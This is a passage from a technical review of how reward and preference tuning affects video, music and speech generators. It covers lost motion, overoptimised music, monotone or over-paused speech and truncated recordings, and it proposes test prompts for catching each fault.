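Damage can also show which faults need the most prompts. Before tuning, the developer can apply several kinds of mild damage to the base model's output and see which leave the reward unchanged or raise it. If slowing a video raises the reward, the suite needs many prompts that require movement. If flattening the pitch of speech leaves the reward unchanged, the suite needs questions, emotional lines and sentences with emphasized words. The suite should also include prompts where the base model produces the requested action with visible flaws, because tuning may remove the flaws by removing the action.

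## Video models before and after reward tuning

Wu and colleagues, who developed the DenseDPO method at Snap, first ran ordinary DPO on their own text-to-video model and tested it on VideoJAM-bench and MotionBench, two suites full of difficult movement. The tuned model's videos looked better, were more coherent and followed the prompts more closely, but they contained less motion.

### How choosing the cleaner clip removes motion

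For ordinary DPO, Wu and colleagues generated two five-second videos for each of 30,000 prompts, starting each video from unrelated random noise. Two annotators compared each pair, and a reviewer corrected their errors. About 10,000 pairs remained after the researchers removed ties.

Two videos generated from unrelated noise usually differ in layout and amount of motion, and the one with less motion tends to be cleaner. Annotators who choose the cleaner video therefore tend to choose less motion, and DPO makes videos with less motion more likely. Wu and colleagues compare this to a known bias in language model tuning, where annotators favour longer answers.

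The instructions may have added to the bias. Annotators had to consider fit to the prompt, visual quality and temporal consistency, but not the amount of motion. If a video showed a gymnast who never left the mat, annotators could mark it down only for not following the prompt.

GPT-4o had filtered the tuning prompts for challenging movement, keeping descriptions such as a figure skater's leap and rejecting those of slow-motion footage. A shortage of lively prompts therefore did not cause the loss of motion, and tuning on them is evidently not enough to prevent it.

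A reward model can inherit the same bias. VisionReward scores separate qualities of a video and combines them with weights fitted to people's choices. Wu and colleagues point out that those choices correlated negatively with the movement of objects. They took 10,000 generated videos and made a frozen copy of each by repeating one frame. VisionReward preferred the frozen copy 68% to 71% of the time, depending on which frame they repeated. VideoReward, which simply averages its separate scores, preferred it only 18% to 20% of the time. However, VideoReward's overall score was close to chance on the motion ladder.

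Wu and colleagues do not report how often their annotators chose the calmer video, so this evidence for the bias is indirect. A better test is whether reward tuning preserves motion when both videos in a pair move in the same way.

### Pairs with matched motion

To make such pairs, Wu and colleagues started from real footage. They mixed a real video $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_{\eta} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon,$$

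with $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, so that 20% to 35% of the mixture came from the footage. The model then removed the noise. Doing this twice with different noise gave two versions of the same scene. The early steps of noise removal determine the overall movement, and this procedure skips them, so both versions keep the movement of the real video. With footage of a backflip, both gymnasts flip, and an annotator can choose the one with the intact arm.

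DPO on these pairs preserved most of the motion, but it improved visual quality and fit to the prompt less than ordinary DPO did. One problem is that DPO pushes the model away from everything in the rejected video, including the parts that look as good as those in the preferred one. Wu and colleagues checked this on an image model by blurring a small patch in the middle of 5,195 pictures. The model's prediction error was higher for the blurred copies even outside the patch, and the difference grew as the blur increased. With DPO, the push away from the blurred copy would therefore outweigh the pull towards the intact one even where the two were identical, and the model would get worse at generating those areas.

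DenseDPO reduces this problem by recording when each video is better. Annotators compare the two videos, $a$ and $b$, one second at a time. For segment $f$, the label $\ell_f$ is 1 if $a$ is better and −1 if $b$ is better, and tied segments drop out. Let $s_f$ be the tuned model's error in removing noise from that segment minus the base model's error. Training then minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta \sum_f \ell_f\,\big[s_f(a)-s_f(b)\big]\Big).$$

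The loss falls when the model gets better at the preferred segment relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula, with one segment covering the whole video.

Labelling 10,000 pairs this way took about as much annotation time as giving one verdict on each of 30,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues also combined the segment labels into one majority verdict per video and tuned on those verdicts. This worked about as well as tuning on ordinary whole-video labels, so DenseDPO's advantage came from labelling segments rather than from more careful annotators.

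Tuning on matched pairs preserves motion less well when a program, rather than a person, labels them. On VideoJAM-bench, VisionReward's separate motion score was 0.680 for the base model, 0.652 after tuning on pairs labelled by people, and about 0.62 after tuning on pairs labelled by VisionReward or GPT o3. When GPT o3 labelled one-second segments for DenseDPO, however, the score was 0.672.

### The same damage on two suites

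The table shows the amount of motion before and after tuning. VBench's dynamic degree is the percentage of videos that are not static.

| Model | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | VisionReward motion, VideoJAM-bench | VisionReward motion, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.16 | 83.69 | 0.680 | 0.840 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.25 | 72.55 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
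| DPO on matched pairs | 84.69 | 79.95 | 0.652 | 0.839 |
| DenseDPO | 85.38 | 84.73 | 0.680 | 0.858 |

Ordinary DPO lowered dynamic degree by 3.9 points on VideoJAM-bench and by 11.1 points on MotionBench, almost three times as much. It lowered VisionReward's motion score by 0.145 on VideoJAM-bench and by 0.131 on MotionBench, so the drop on this measure was slightly larger on VideoJAM-bench. All four comparisons use the same base and tuned models and differ only in the prompts and the measure.

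On VideoJAM-bench, dynamic degree fell by 3.9 points. Wu and colleagues generated five videos for each of the benchmark's 128 prompts, so about 25 more of the 640 videos were static. If the videos were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, and the fall would be hard to distinguish from chance. A developer who had only this result might well have dismissed the loss. On MotionBench, which has 419 prompts, the fall is almost nine times the standard error.

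Dynamic degree probably understates the loss of motion because a slowed video still counts as moving. Ordinary DPO may have slowed many of the VideoJAM-bench videos without stopping them, but stopped more of the MotionBench videos. The study does not test this explanation, but directly comparing the optical flow in each pair of videos would.

The model tuned on matched pairs is even harder to judge. On VideoJAM-bench, its dynamic degree rose slightly but its VisionReward motion score fell. On MotionBench, its dynamic degree fell by 3.7 points and its VisionReward motion score hardly changed. A developer could report either that matching had preserved motion or that it had not, depending on which suite and measure they chose. Only DenseDPO equalled or exceeded the base model on both measures in both suites.

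Ordinary DPO also raised smoothness, from 92.40 to 93.43 on VideoJAM-bench and from 93.56 to 97.43 on MotionBench. Subject consistency rose by about three points on both. Less motion in the videos could explain these gains, but DenseDPO made nearly the same gains without losing motion.

### What people compared

Wu and colleagues also ran a human study on all 128 prompts of VideoJAM-bench. Participants gave separate preferences for fit to the prompt, visual quality, temporal consistency and amount of motion. They preferred DenseDPO to the base model on all four. They also preferred it to ordinary DPO on motion, but found little difference between the two on the rest. They preferred the model tuned on matched pairs to ordinary DPO on motion, but not on the other qualities.

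Human raters did not compare ordinary DPO with the base model, so the direct evidence that ordinary DPO reduced motion comes from automatic scores. Raters did see less motion in its videos than in those of the other two tuned models, which supports the finding indirectly. The study does not show whether viewers would mind the reduced motion.

A useful follow-up would show people videos from ordinary DPO and the base model on MotionBench prompts. It would ask which video is better overall and which has more of the requested movement, since overall preference alone may not reveal the loss of movement.

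Wu and colleagues mention two earlier cases in which motion fell after preference tuning. The VisionReward paper reports it for the video model CogVideoX, and the paper on the VideoDPO method reports it for VideoCrafter2. But a different reward can reverse this effect.

### Rewards that raised motion

Zhang and colleagues tuned the open model OpenSora with OnlineVPO, a form of DPO that makes its preference pairs during training. The model generates several videos for a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a pair. The reward model was usually VideoScore, which rates several qualities separately, so the researchers could tune on one quality at a time and measure the result with VBench.

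| Quality used for ranking | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44 | 95.35 | 52.74 |
| Temporal consistency | 43 | 97.58 | 55.37 |
| Visual quality | 38 | 96.56 | 52.97 |
| Fit to the prompt | 44 | 96.19 | 50.52 |
| Amount of motion | 57 | 92.09 | 49.02 |
| Average of all | 55 | 95.37 | 51.33 |

Ranking by amount of motion raised dynamic degree by 13 points but lowered consistency and aesthetic quality. Ranking by the average raised dynamic degree by 11 points, left consistency unchanged and lowered aesthetic quality by 1.4 points. Zhang and colleagues considered the averaged result mediocre and used temporal consistency for their main model. A developer who cared more about motion could reasonably have preferred the average. However, dynamic degree also counts camera movement and unwanted shaking, and people did not judge the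 models tuned on the motion or average rankings.

The three image rewards tested did little harm to motion. Dynamic degree ended at 40.1 with an aesthetic score, 42.0 with MPS and 46.0 with ImageReward. Tuning with a reward that cannot measure movement therefore does not necessarily remove movement, at least with this method and base model.

The timing of the pairs mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues used VideoScore to make all the pairs before training, dynamic degree fell from 44 to 28. They attribute this method's weaker results to the model changing during training while the pairs stay the same. The base model also mattered. With pairs made during training, OpenSora lost only one point, but CogVideoX-2B fell from 55.55 to 39.39. Zhang and colleagues call this a slight trade-off, although it is a loss of more than a quarter. Li, Gao and colleagues, who tuned the same model directly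 on VideoScore, also saw its motion fall sharply.

Ten users compared the tuned OpenSora with the original on VBench prompts and preferred the tuned version. They judged only overall quality, and tuning had hardly changed the amount of motion in OpenSora's videos. The study did not include CogVideoX-2B, whose videos did lose motion after tuning.

### Motion lost without a reward

A model can also lose motion before reward tuning begins. Many developers first do supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller collection of real videos without a reward. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this stage in models that turn a still image into a video. After Stable Video Diffusion was fine-tuned on about 4,000 clips of real footage, the share of its videos that VBench counted as moving fell from 67% to 33%.

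The table compares the fine-tuned model with three models tuned using preferences or rewards. The motion score is a separate automatic measure of how much movement a video contains. VBench's motion average combines dynamic degree, smoothness and freedom from flicker.

| Model | Motion score | VBench motion average | VBench appearance average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.39 | 85.89 | 83.68 |
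| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.69 | 76.09 | 85.07 |
| DenseDPO | 4.34 | 86.03 | 83.73 |
| Flow-GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 4.44 | 86.67 | 83.61 |
| SHIFT | 4.40 | 86.70 | 83.69 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered dynamic degree by 34 points, but the VBench motion average fell by fewer than 10 because it also includes smoothness and freedom from flicker, which are easy to achieve in a video with little motion. The Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, improved from 396 to 323 (lower is better). Ye and colleagues warn that this distance depends mostly on how individual frames look.

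A developer who measures only the original and final models could therefore blame the reward for damage done by supervised fine-tuning. The test also needs to measure the model after supervised fine-tuning and before reward tuning. Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause this damage, however. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on videos chosen for their movement, dynamic degree changed by about one point, down on one suite and up on the other.

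The other three methods in the table left the amount of motion almost unchanged. Ye and colleagues applied them to the original model, not the fine-tuned one, so the results show that reward tuning can preserve motion but not that it can restore lost motion. Results were similar for a second model, Wan2.2, whose motion score fell from 2.96 to 1.94 with supervised fine-tuning but only to 2.93 with SHIFT.

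SHIFT's first reward starts from a simple idea about moving objects. If a point in the picture moves, its brightness should move with it. The departure from this rule is

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I,$$

where $I$ is brightness and $\mathbf{u}$ is the estimated velocity. The obvious reward would favour a small $\delta$, but when Ye and colleagues tried to minimise it directly, they got blurry, static videos. A frozen video satisfies the rule perfectly. They instead trained a network to tell the patterns of $\delta$ in real videos from those in generated ones, and rewarded the generator for patterns that look real. A second reward does the same for the paths of points tracked through the whole clip.

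Even these rewards needed safeguards. In a version with only the first reward, the VBench motion average rose to 91.01, the highest in the study, but the appearance average fell to 81.62 and the separate motion score to 4.29. To prevent this, the full method keeps retraining the reward networks on the generator's latest videos and coordinates the tuning more closely with continued training on real footage. At the same point in training, its separate motion score was 4.35 and its appearance average was 83.63, both close to the base model's.

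The measures of motion disagreed here too. More of one intermediate version's videos moved than the base model's (a dynamic degree of about 76%, compared with 67%), but its motion score was lower (4.14, compared with 4.39), indicating less movement. Viewers could have judged which result better matched what they saw, but the paper's main results are all automatic.

### Decline during training

The result of a before-and-after test also depends on when tuning stops. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) tracks Wan2.1's overall VBench-2.0 score as the model trains on different rewards. With PickScore, the image reward trained on Pick-a-Pic, the score fell early and ended far below the base model's. With VideoAlign, another name for VideoReward, the score rose at first and then gradually declined, so a developer could have reported an improvement or a loss depending on when they stopped.

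The paper's own reward comes from a vision-language model that answers questions about fit to the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality, and explains its answers. The model tuned with this reward stayed above the base model for longer but also collapsed after about 3,000 steps. The table gives results for the best version of each model.

| VBench-2.0 score | Base model | PickScore | VideoAlign | Question-based reward |
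|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 53.79 | 35.97 | 49.64 | 54.58 |
| Common sense | 55.52 | 55.23 | 56.09 | 56.96 |
| Controllability | 26.59 | 23.88 | 26.32 | 27.98 |
| Human fidelity | 80.65 | 81.89 | 81.43 | 80.51 |
| Physics | 48.40 | 51.13 | 54.26 | 56.85 |
| Overall (average of the five) | 52.99 | 49.62 | 53.55 | 55.38 |

The PickScore model's overall loss comes almost entirely from creativity. Its creativity score fell by 17.8 points, which lowered the average by 3.6 points, slightly more than the total loss of 3.4. The model beat the base model on physics and human fidelity. Its diversity score fell from 58.6 to 29.5, but viewers who see only one video per prompt would miss this drop.

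VideoAlign's overall gain of 0.56 points comes from a single run and could be partly luck, because three runs with the question-based reward ranged from 55.22 to 55.72.

Tuning on questions about only fit to the prompt, only visual quality or only physics left the overall score below the base model's, while tuning on all three together raised it by 2.4 points. The physics questions alone improved physics but lowered the creativity score to 37.04, almost as low as with PickScore.

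VBench-2.0 has no general measure of motion, so these scores don't measure whether the tuned models generate less of it. The closest measure, motion rationality, stayed within a point of the base model's 37.36 after tuning with either PickScore or VideoAlign, but a slowed action can still pass that test.

People judged only the model tuned with the question-based reward. Sixteen annotators each compared it with the base model on 600 pairs of videos from 200 prompts, choosing the video that followed the prompt more faithfully. The tuned model won 29% of the comparisons, tied 54% and lost 17%. Its win rate is 63% without ties and 56% if each tie counts as half a win. This supports the paper's claim that its question-based reward improves fit to the prompt, but the decline under PickScore and VideoAlign was measured only with automatic scores.

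## Music and speech models before and after reward tuning

Cideron and colleagues tuned MusicLM in several ways and asked listeners to compare the results directly with the base model. Few of the video studies made this comparison for the models that lost motion. Listeners clearly preferred the tuned music, but the researchers had chosen which versions to test partly by listening to them. Later studies of speech report more obvious damage, including monotone delivery, too many pauses, and recordings that stop too early or never stop.

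### Three rewards for one music model

The first reward measures how well the music fits its caption. MuLan, the network that links text to music, turns the caption and a ten-second clip into two lists of numbers, and the reward is the cosine similarity between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. MusicLM's clips last 30 seconds, so the researchers scored three ten-second segments and averaged the results. The average ignores the order of the segments, so if a caption asks for a quiet intro followed by a loud chorus, a clip that starts with the chorus could earn the same reward as one that follows the caption.

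The second reward measures acoustic quality. It comes from a network that predicts the mean opinion score of a 20-second clip. Three raters scored each of the network's training clips and were told to judge the sound quality, not the music.

The third reward comes from a model of user preferences. Members of the public typed a caption into a web page, heard two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one of them, with no instructions about what to listen for. The reward model was trained on about 300,000 of these choices and predicted new ones with 60% accuracy. This accuracy depended on starting the training from MusicLM, since a reward model trained from scratch did no better than chance.

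All the tuning used reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. For the listening test, the researchers generated clips from 101 prompts. Three raters judged each pair of clips, giving 303 ratings per comparison. The raters had more than six years' experience listening to varied musical styles and gave each clip a single score from 1 to 5.

| Version | Tuned on | Win rate against base model | Average rating |
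|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | text match and acoustic quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | user preferences | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | text match and quality, then user preferences | 87% | 3.82 |

The win rates leave out ties. MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R in 66% of their comparisons and MusicRL-U in 62%.

MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U got the same average rating, although tuning raised the text-match score from 0.58 to 0.71 for MusicRL-R and lowered it to 0.55 for MusicRL-U. Listeners may hardly notice differences of this size, or they may have noticed but liked something else about MusicRL-U's music. A single rating per clip is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

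### When to stop tuning

The user-preference reward was the easiest to overoptimise. Cideron and colleagues report that this took fewer than 2,000 training steps, while the other two rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. Further tuning on user preferences could sharply reduce the text-match score. The reward does little to prevent this, since it predicted users' choices about as well without the captions.

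After 10,000 steps of tuning on acoustic quality alone, the user-preference reward model began to give the music lower scores, which is a different warning sign. However, both signs come from automatic measurements, and the user-preference model wrongly predicts 40% of users' choices.

The researchers used automatic scores and their own listening to decide which versions to test. They chose MusicRL-R after 10,000 of its 20,000 steps and MusicRL-U after 2,000 of its 5,000. Overoptimisation begins at roughly that point for MusicRL-U, so raters may have heard some early damage, but they did not hear the later versions. The 74% win rate shows that tuning on user choices can help if it stops in time. To measure the harm from stopping too late, a developcould play listeners clips generated from the same prompts after, for example, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps.

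The study's main scores do not measure variety, and raters who heard one clip per prompt could not tell whether a tuned model always produced technopop for "upbeat workout music". To check this, a developer could play raters several clips from each model for a few open-ended prompts. Whole songs would need a separate test, because a 30-second clip is too short to show whether tuning has damaged how a song develops.

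### Clear words in a flat voice

Many speech models earn rewards for words that a recogniser can transcribe correctly, and Shin and colleagues found that such a reward can severely damage prosody. Their base model had learned from about 36,000 hours of Korean speech before its final training on call-centre recordings of one woman. They then tuned it with reinforcement learning on 1.6 million text prompts. The reward combined two values between 0 and 1. The first, $U_c$, is high when the character error rate (CER) is low, and the second, $U_\ell$, is a likelihood score from the recogniser:

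$$R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell}.$$

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of $U_c$ and $U_\ell$, so it stays low if either value is low. For example, if $U_c$ is 0.9 and $U_\ell$ is 0.3, the reward is 0.5, whereas an ordinary weighted average would be 0.66. Neither value directly measures pitch, so the model can speak in a monotone without losing any reward.

Shin and colleagues converted listeners' votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual scale, a model rated $d$ points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

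$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

The table includes a model with an added reward for speaker likeness and three rounds of DPO.

| Model | CER | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Tuned on transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
| Tuned on transcription and speaker likeness | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

Tuning on transcription lowered the character error rate by 0.7 percentage points, or about ten characters in total if the 50 test utterances average 30 characters each. The Elo rating fell by 396 points, which implies that listeners would choose the base model over the tuned one about 91% of the time. The range of pitch also narrowed.

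Shin and colleagues call this prosodic collapse. The evidence for it is strong because the pitch measurements agree with the listeners' votes.

### Adding speaker likeness

To make the speech less monotonous, Shin and colleagues added a reward for resembling the target speaker. The likeness score improved, but the character error rate rose to 42.63%, and the model often failed to end its recordings. Listeners still rated the new model 125 points above the monotone one, which suggests they strongly disliked the flat delivery.

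A likeness reward does not always cause such problems. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two speech models from Inworld. In one experiment, the developers tuned the smaller model on an equally weighted sum of rewards for word accuracy, speaker likeness and sound quality, which was estimated automatically with DNSMOS. All three rewards improved during training. Shin and colleagues used a harmonic mean instead of a sum, but the two studies also differ in their models, data and languages, so the cause of the instability remains unclear.

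The Inworld experiments did not include a reward for prosody, although the report says developers could add one. Reward tuning lowered the smaller model's average word error rate from 7.9% to 6.3% on English texts of different lengths. In the listening test, about 20 annotators typed their own text and chose between two systems. The larger model won 59% to 61% of its comparisons with three commercial rivals.

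The test did not include either model as it was before reward tuning. Even if tuning had flattened the speech, the tuned models could have beaten their rivals by sounding clearer or having more pleasant voices. Including the earlier versions would have shown whether listeners preferred the speech before or after tuning.

### Tuning on 200 choices at a time

The three DPO rounds in the table used human choices about prosody instead of an automatic reward. In each round, Shin and colleagues generated new pairs of recordings, collected 200 choices and tuned the model from the previous round. They write that the Elo rating "rises" to 1096.5 after the first round. This is higher than the ratings of the two models tuned on transcription, but 54 points lower than that of the base model, from which DPO tuning started. Only the second round produced a higher rating than the base model's.

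That 40-point lead could easily be due to chance. The 596 votes were spread over nine systems, so each system took part in about 132 comparisons. Even if all the votes were independent, the standard error of a single rating would be roughly 30 points. The 396-point fall after tuning on transcription is too large to be due to chance.

The rating then dropped by 126 points in the third round. Shin and colleagues suggest that new choices become less informative as the model changes less from round to round. This could explain why the rating stopped rising, but not why it fell. Chance and drift may each account for some of the drop. Each round penalised drift from the previous round's model, not the original base model, so the model could move further from the base each time.

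### Rewarding style as well as clear words

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, found similar flattening in Mandarin. Their model speaks lines from Chinese dramas. It receives the line, descriptions of the scene and characters, and sometimes recordings of the earlier dialogue.

To measure style, they used another model trained to continue speech. This model receives the text of the line, the generated recording and the text again. It then calculates how likely the original actor's reading would be as the next recording. The score, called MCLP, is

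$$\text{MCLP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(z_k \mid \text{text},\ \text{generated speech},\ \text{text},\ z_1,\dots,z_{k-1}),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the audio tokens of the actor's reading. If the generated speech has a similar style, the actor's reading should be easier to predict, and the score will be closer to zero.

The full reward is zero if the CER exceeds 20%. Otherwise it is

$$R = \text{MCLP} + 15 - 10\,\text{CER}.$$

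Ren and colleagues also tuned one model without the style score and another without the CER. Forty-eight trained annotators rated how well the delivery in 30 test cases suited the scene and character, on a scale from 0.5 to 5. They were told to ignore irrelevant differences in voice or sound quality. The CER and MCLP columns are for tests in which the model was given audio of the earlier dialogue.

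| Reward | CER | MCLP | Style rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reward tuning) | 3.33% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| Transcription only | 0.78% | −4.752 | 2.33 |
| Style only | 61.14% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| Both | 1.13% | −4.636 | 3.58 |

Tuning on transcription alone made the speech flatter and lowered the style rating by 0.85, even though the researchers had used a classifier to remove tuning lines with neutral delivery. As in Wu and colleagues' video experiment with ordinary DPO, lively tuning prompts did not prevent the loss.

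Tuning on style alone gave the best style score (MCLP) and the worst human rating. The model added repetitive sounds at the ends of its recordings, which raised the score but made the speech hard to understand. The score had seemed reliable before tuning because, when two recordings differed by more than 0.1 in MCLP, annotators rated the higher-scoring one better more than 80% of the time.

The combined reward worked much better, partly because the model could gain little reward by improving style at the expense of clear words. A one-percentage-point increase in CER lowers the reward by 0.1 points, slightly more than the model's entire gain in MCLP.

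### Too many pauses

Reward tuning can also exaggerate a feature that listeners like in moderation. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a Cantonese model to speak to older people as experienced healthcare workers do. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 texts twice, once for older listeners and once in a neutral news style.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the recordings for older listeners, without a reward. They then trained a reward model to score those recordings above neutral or generated speech, and combined its score with a reward for correct pronunciation.

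| Speech | Silence per recording | Total length | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 5.4 s | 19.3 s | 3.45 |
| Fine-tuned model, before reward tuning | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 3.55 |
| Tuned on a fixed reward | 11.5 s | 27.6 s | 2.70 |
| Tuned on an updated reward | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 3.78 |

Tuning on the fixed reward made the recordings eight seconds longer, and about three-quarters of the added time was silence. Han and colleagues conclude that the model had overdone the professionals' slow delivery. In one example, the reward model scored two generated versions at 3.50 and 3.67 and the real recording at 2.67. Syllable errors also rose from 9.9% to 11.6%, even though the reward included pronunciation.

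This model's pitch varied 18% more than in the real recordings, so a test for monotone speech alone would have missed the problem. The developer also has to measure pauses and ask listeners about the pace.

To fix the problem, Han and colleagues repeatedly added the model's latest recordings to the reward model's training data and ranked them below the professionals' recordings. With the updated reward, the amount of silence returned to normal and the rating rose to 3.78. The SHIFT video study used a similar safeguard, repeatedly retraining its reward networks.

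Eight people aged 66 to 83 gave the ratings, each hearing ten utterances per system. The 95% confidence intervals for the fixed-reward model and the fine-tuned model do not overlap, which is good evidence that these listeners disliked the extra pauses. Eight people are too few to represent older listeners in general, but their ratings are more relevant to this model than those of a larger group of younger people would be.

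### Speech that stops too early

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) encountered truncated speech while trying to reduce skipped, repeated and mispronounced words. They had found that a speech model made more of these errors when its predictions of the next audio token were less certain, with a correlation of 0.64 across 200 difficult utterances.

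Their method, GOAT, therefore gives higher rewards to sequences of tokens that the original model considers likely. If the tokens have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the reward is

$$R=(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/T}, \qquad 0<T<1.$$

A smaller $T$ increases the advantage of likely sequences. During training, some models learned to cut recordings off abruptly. This may be because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. If every token had a probability of 0.5, leaving out ten tokens would make the product about 1,000 times larger. With $T=0.5$, the reward would be about a million times larger. An end marker in the middle of a sentence would lower the reward because it is unlikely, but it occurs only once.

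Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by starting at $T=1$ and gradually lowering $T$. They also varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model. The version tuned longest on Chinese speech lowered the character error rate (CER) on difficult Mandarin sentences from 8.2% to 6.4%, using the base model's standard way of choosing tokens.

CER usually detects truncated speech because missing words count as errors, but it does not detect dull delivery. On the difficult sentences, this version's next-token uncertainty was about 60% lower than the base model's. That may help with pronunciation but could also make delivery more uniform.

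The main results do not include a listening test that could show whether the model had become duller. Its score on UTMOS, an automatic measure of speech quality, did improve, but UTMOS scores had barely changed when Takagi and colleagues reversed the pitch pattern of Japanese phrases. A listening test with questions and emotional sentences would show whether the speech had lost expression.

### Rewarding emphasis

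A reward can also measure one part of prosody directly. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Silas and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets users mark words for stress with asterisks. They used reinforcement learning to tune only the part that chooses the recording's length, and left the part that generates the speech unchanged. The reward combined word accuracy, speaker likeness and a score for stressing the marked words and no others.

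An automatic detector that was not used in the reward scored the system's emphasis at 0.67 before reward tuning and 0.75 afterwards. Listeners preferred the tuned system's emphasis in 43.7% of comparisons and the earlier system's in 30.0%, with no preference in the rest. However, a simpler system without the added length predictor scored 0.70, and listeners had no significant preference between it and the tuned system (35.5% chose the tuned one and 32.5% the simpler one). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from correcting a mismatch between the length predictor and the speech generator.

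The detector scored the test set's reference recordings, which are also synthetic, at only 0.60. A tuned model that scores higher than its reference may be exaggerating emphasis. Listeners also preferred the tuned system's emphasis, by 53.7% to 36.0%, so they evidently did not find it excessive. In a separate test, listeners rated how human-like the speech sounded compared with real recordings, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −0.94 before reward tuning and −0.95 afterwards.

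Li and colleagues did not measure pitch variation, but these results show no sign of prosodic collapse. Tuning only the length predictor probably helped, because it left the model few ways to change its delivery. The emphasis test included only utterances on which both systems had the same word error rate, which made emphasis easier to judge. But if stronger emphasis had made some words harder to understand, this selection would have removed many of the affected recordings.

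The prompts were 903 utterances from the test set of TinyStress-15k, which covers emphasis, a category the other speech sets lack. The test set contains 1,000 synthetic utterances with stressed words marked, checked by people. The 903 used were those with one or two stressed words.

### Prompts for each kind of damage

Each of these faults needs a prompt that makes it easy to hear. The examples below could supplement an existing suite. The last column lists either a question for the developer to ask listeners or a measurement to take from the recordings.

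| Possible damage | Example prompt | Question or measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Music ignores the caption | "a lone harmonica, with no other instruments" | What instruments do you hear? |
| Music loses variety | "upbeat workout music", generated ten times | How different are the clips? |
| Speech becomes monotone | "She's moving to Norway?" | Is the speaker asking or stating? |
| Delivery does not suit the scene | "You came back", once for a relieved speaker and once for a frightened one | Which scene does this recording belong to? |
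| Emphasis falls on the wrong word | "I ordered two black coffees", with stress on "two" | Was the mistake about the number or the colour? |
| Speech has too many pauses | "Take one white tablet after breakfast and two blue ones before bed" | Does any pause sound out of place? How much of the recording is silence? |
| Speech stops too early | "You can drink anything with this medicine except alcohol" | What should you avoid? |
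| Speech does not stop | any short sentence, played in full | How many recordings reach the length limit? |

Several of the questions put to listeners have a correct answer, so listeners do not have to decide which voice or piece of music they prefer. If they recognise "She's moving to Norway?" as a question in 90% of the base model's recordings but only 55% of the tuned model's, the tuned model is clearly worse at conveying that the sentence is a question, even if its voice sounds more polished.

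As with video, the developer should first check that the base model usually succeeds on each prompt. A separate question about overall preference is still useful, because a clip can recognisably contain every feature the other questions ask about and still sound unpleasant.

Short sentences work well for testing questions and emphasis, but they give a model few places to insert unnecessary pauses, so the test also needs longer instructions and whole paragraphs. Listeners should hear each recording to the end because the repetitive sounds in the role-play study came after the words.

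## Where tuning and test prompts overlap, and what live user prompts add

A prompt that makes a fault easy to hear is less useful as a test if the developer tuned the model on it. Most studies test on prompts not used for tuning, but how much the two sets differ varies widely. Even when the sets share no prompts, the test's scoring programs or human ratings can influence the tuning.

### How six studies separated their prompts

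In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tuned three video generators on pairs of videos chosen using an automatic score. The table compares their prompts with those from four other studies of video, music and speech, and from ImageReward, a study of image generators included for contrast.

| Study | Tuning prompts | Test prompts | Held out by | Had the reward model seen the test source? | Did people judge? |
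|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cideron and colleagues, automatic scores | MusicCaps sentences and tags, song descriptions, user prompts | a random tenth of the same pool | wording | yes, for user prompts | no |
| Cideron and colleagues, listening test | as above | 101 prompts from inside the company | source | no known overlap | yes |
| Wu and colleagues (DenseDPO) | captions of selected videos | VideoJAM-bench and MotionBench | source | no reward model | yes, on VideoJAM-bench |
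| Shin and colleagues | 1.6 million texts of unstated origin | 50 call-centre utterances | unclear | unclear; a speech recogniser supplied the reward | yes |
| Liu and colleagues (VideoDPO) | 10,000 human-written video prompts | VBench | source | the score reused VBench's measures | not in the main results |
| Zhang and colleagues | WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned videos | VBench | source | no known overlap | yes, ten users |
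| Xu and colleagues (ReFL, images) | DiffusionDB | DiffusionDB, and 90 designed prompts | wording; source for the 90 | yes; no known overlap for the 90 | yes |

Five of the six studies used at least one test set from a new source, but MusicRL's tuning prompts show why the details matter.

Cideron and colleagues used LaMDA, a Google language model, to describe 150,000 popular songs, producing about 4 million sentences. They also split 10,028 MusicCaps captions into 35,333 sentences, took 23,906 short tags from the same collection and added the 300,000 user prompts. Song descriptions make up about 92% of the pool, user prompts 7% and MusicCaps text just over 1%.

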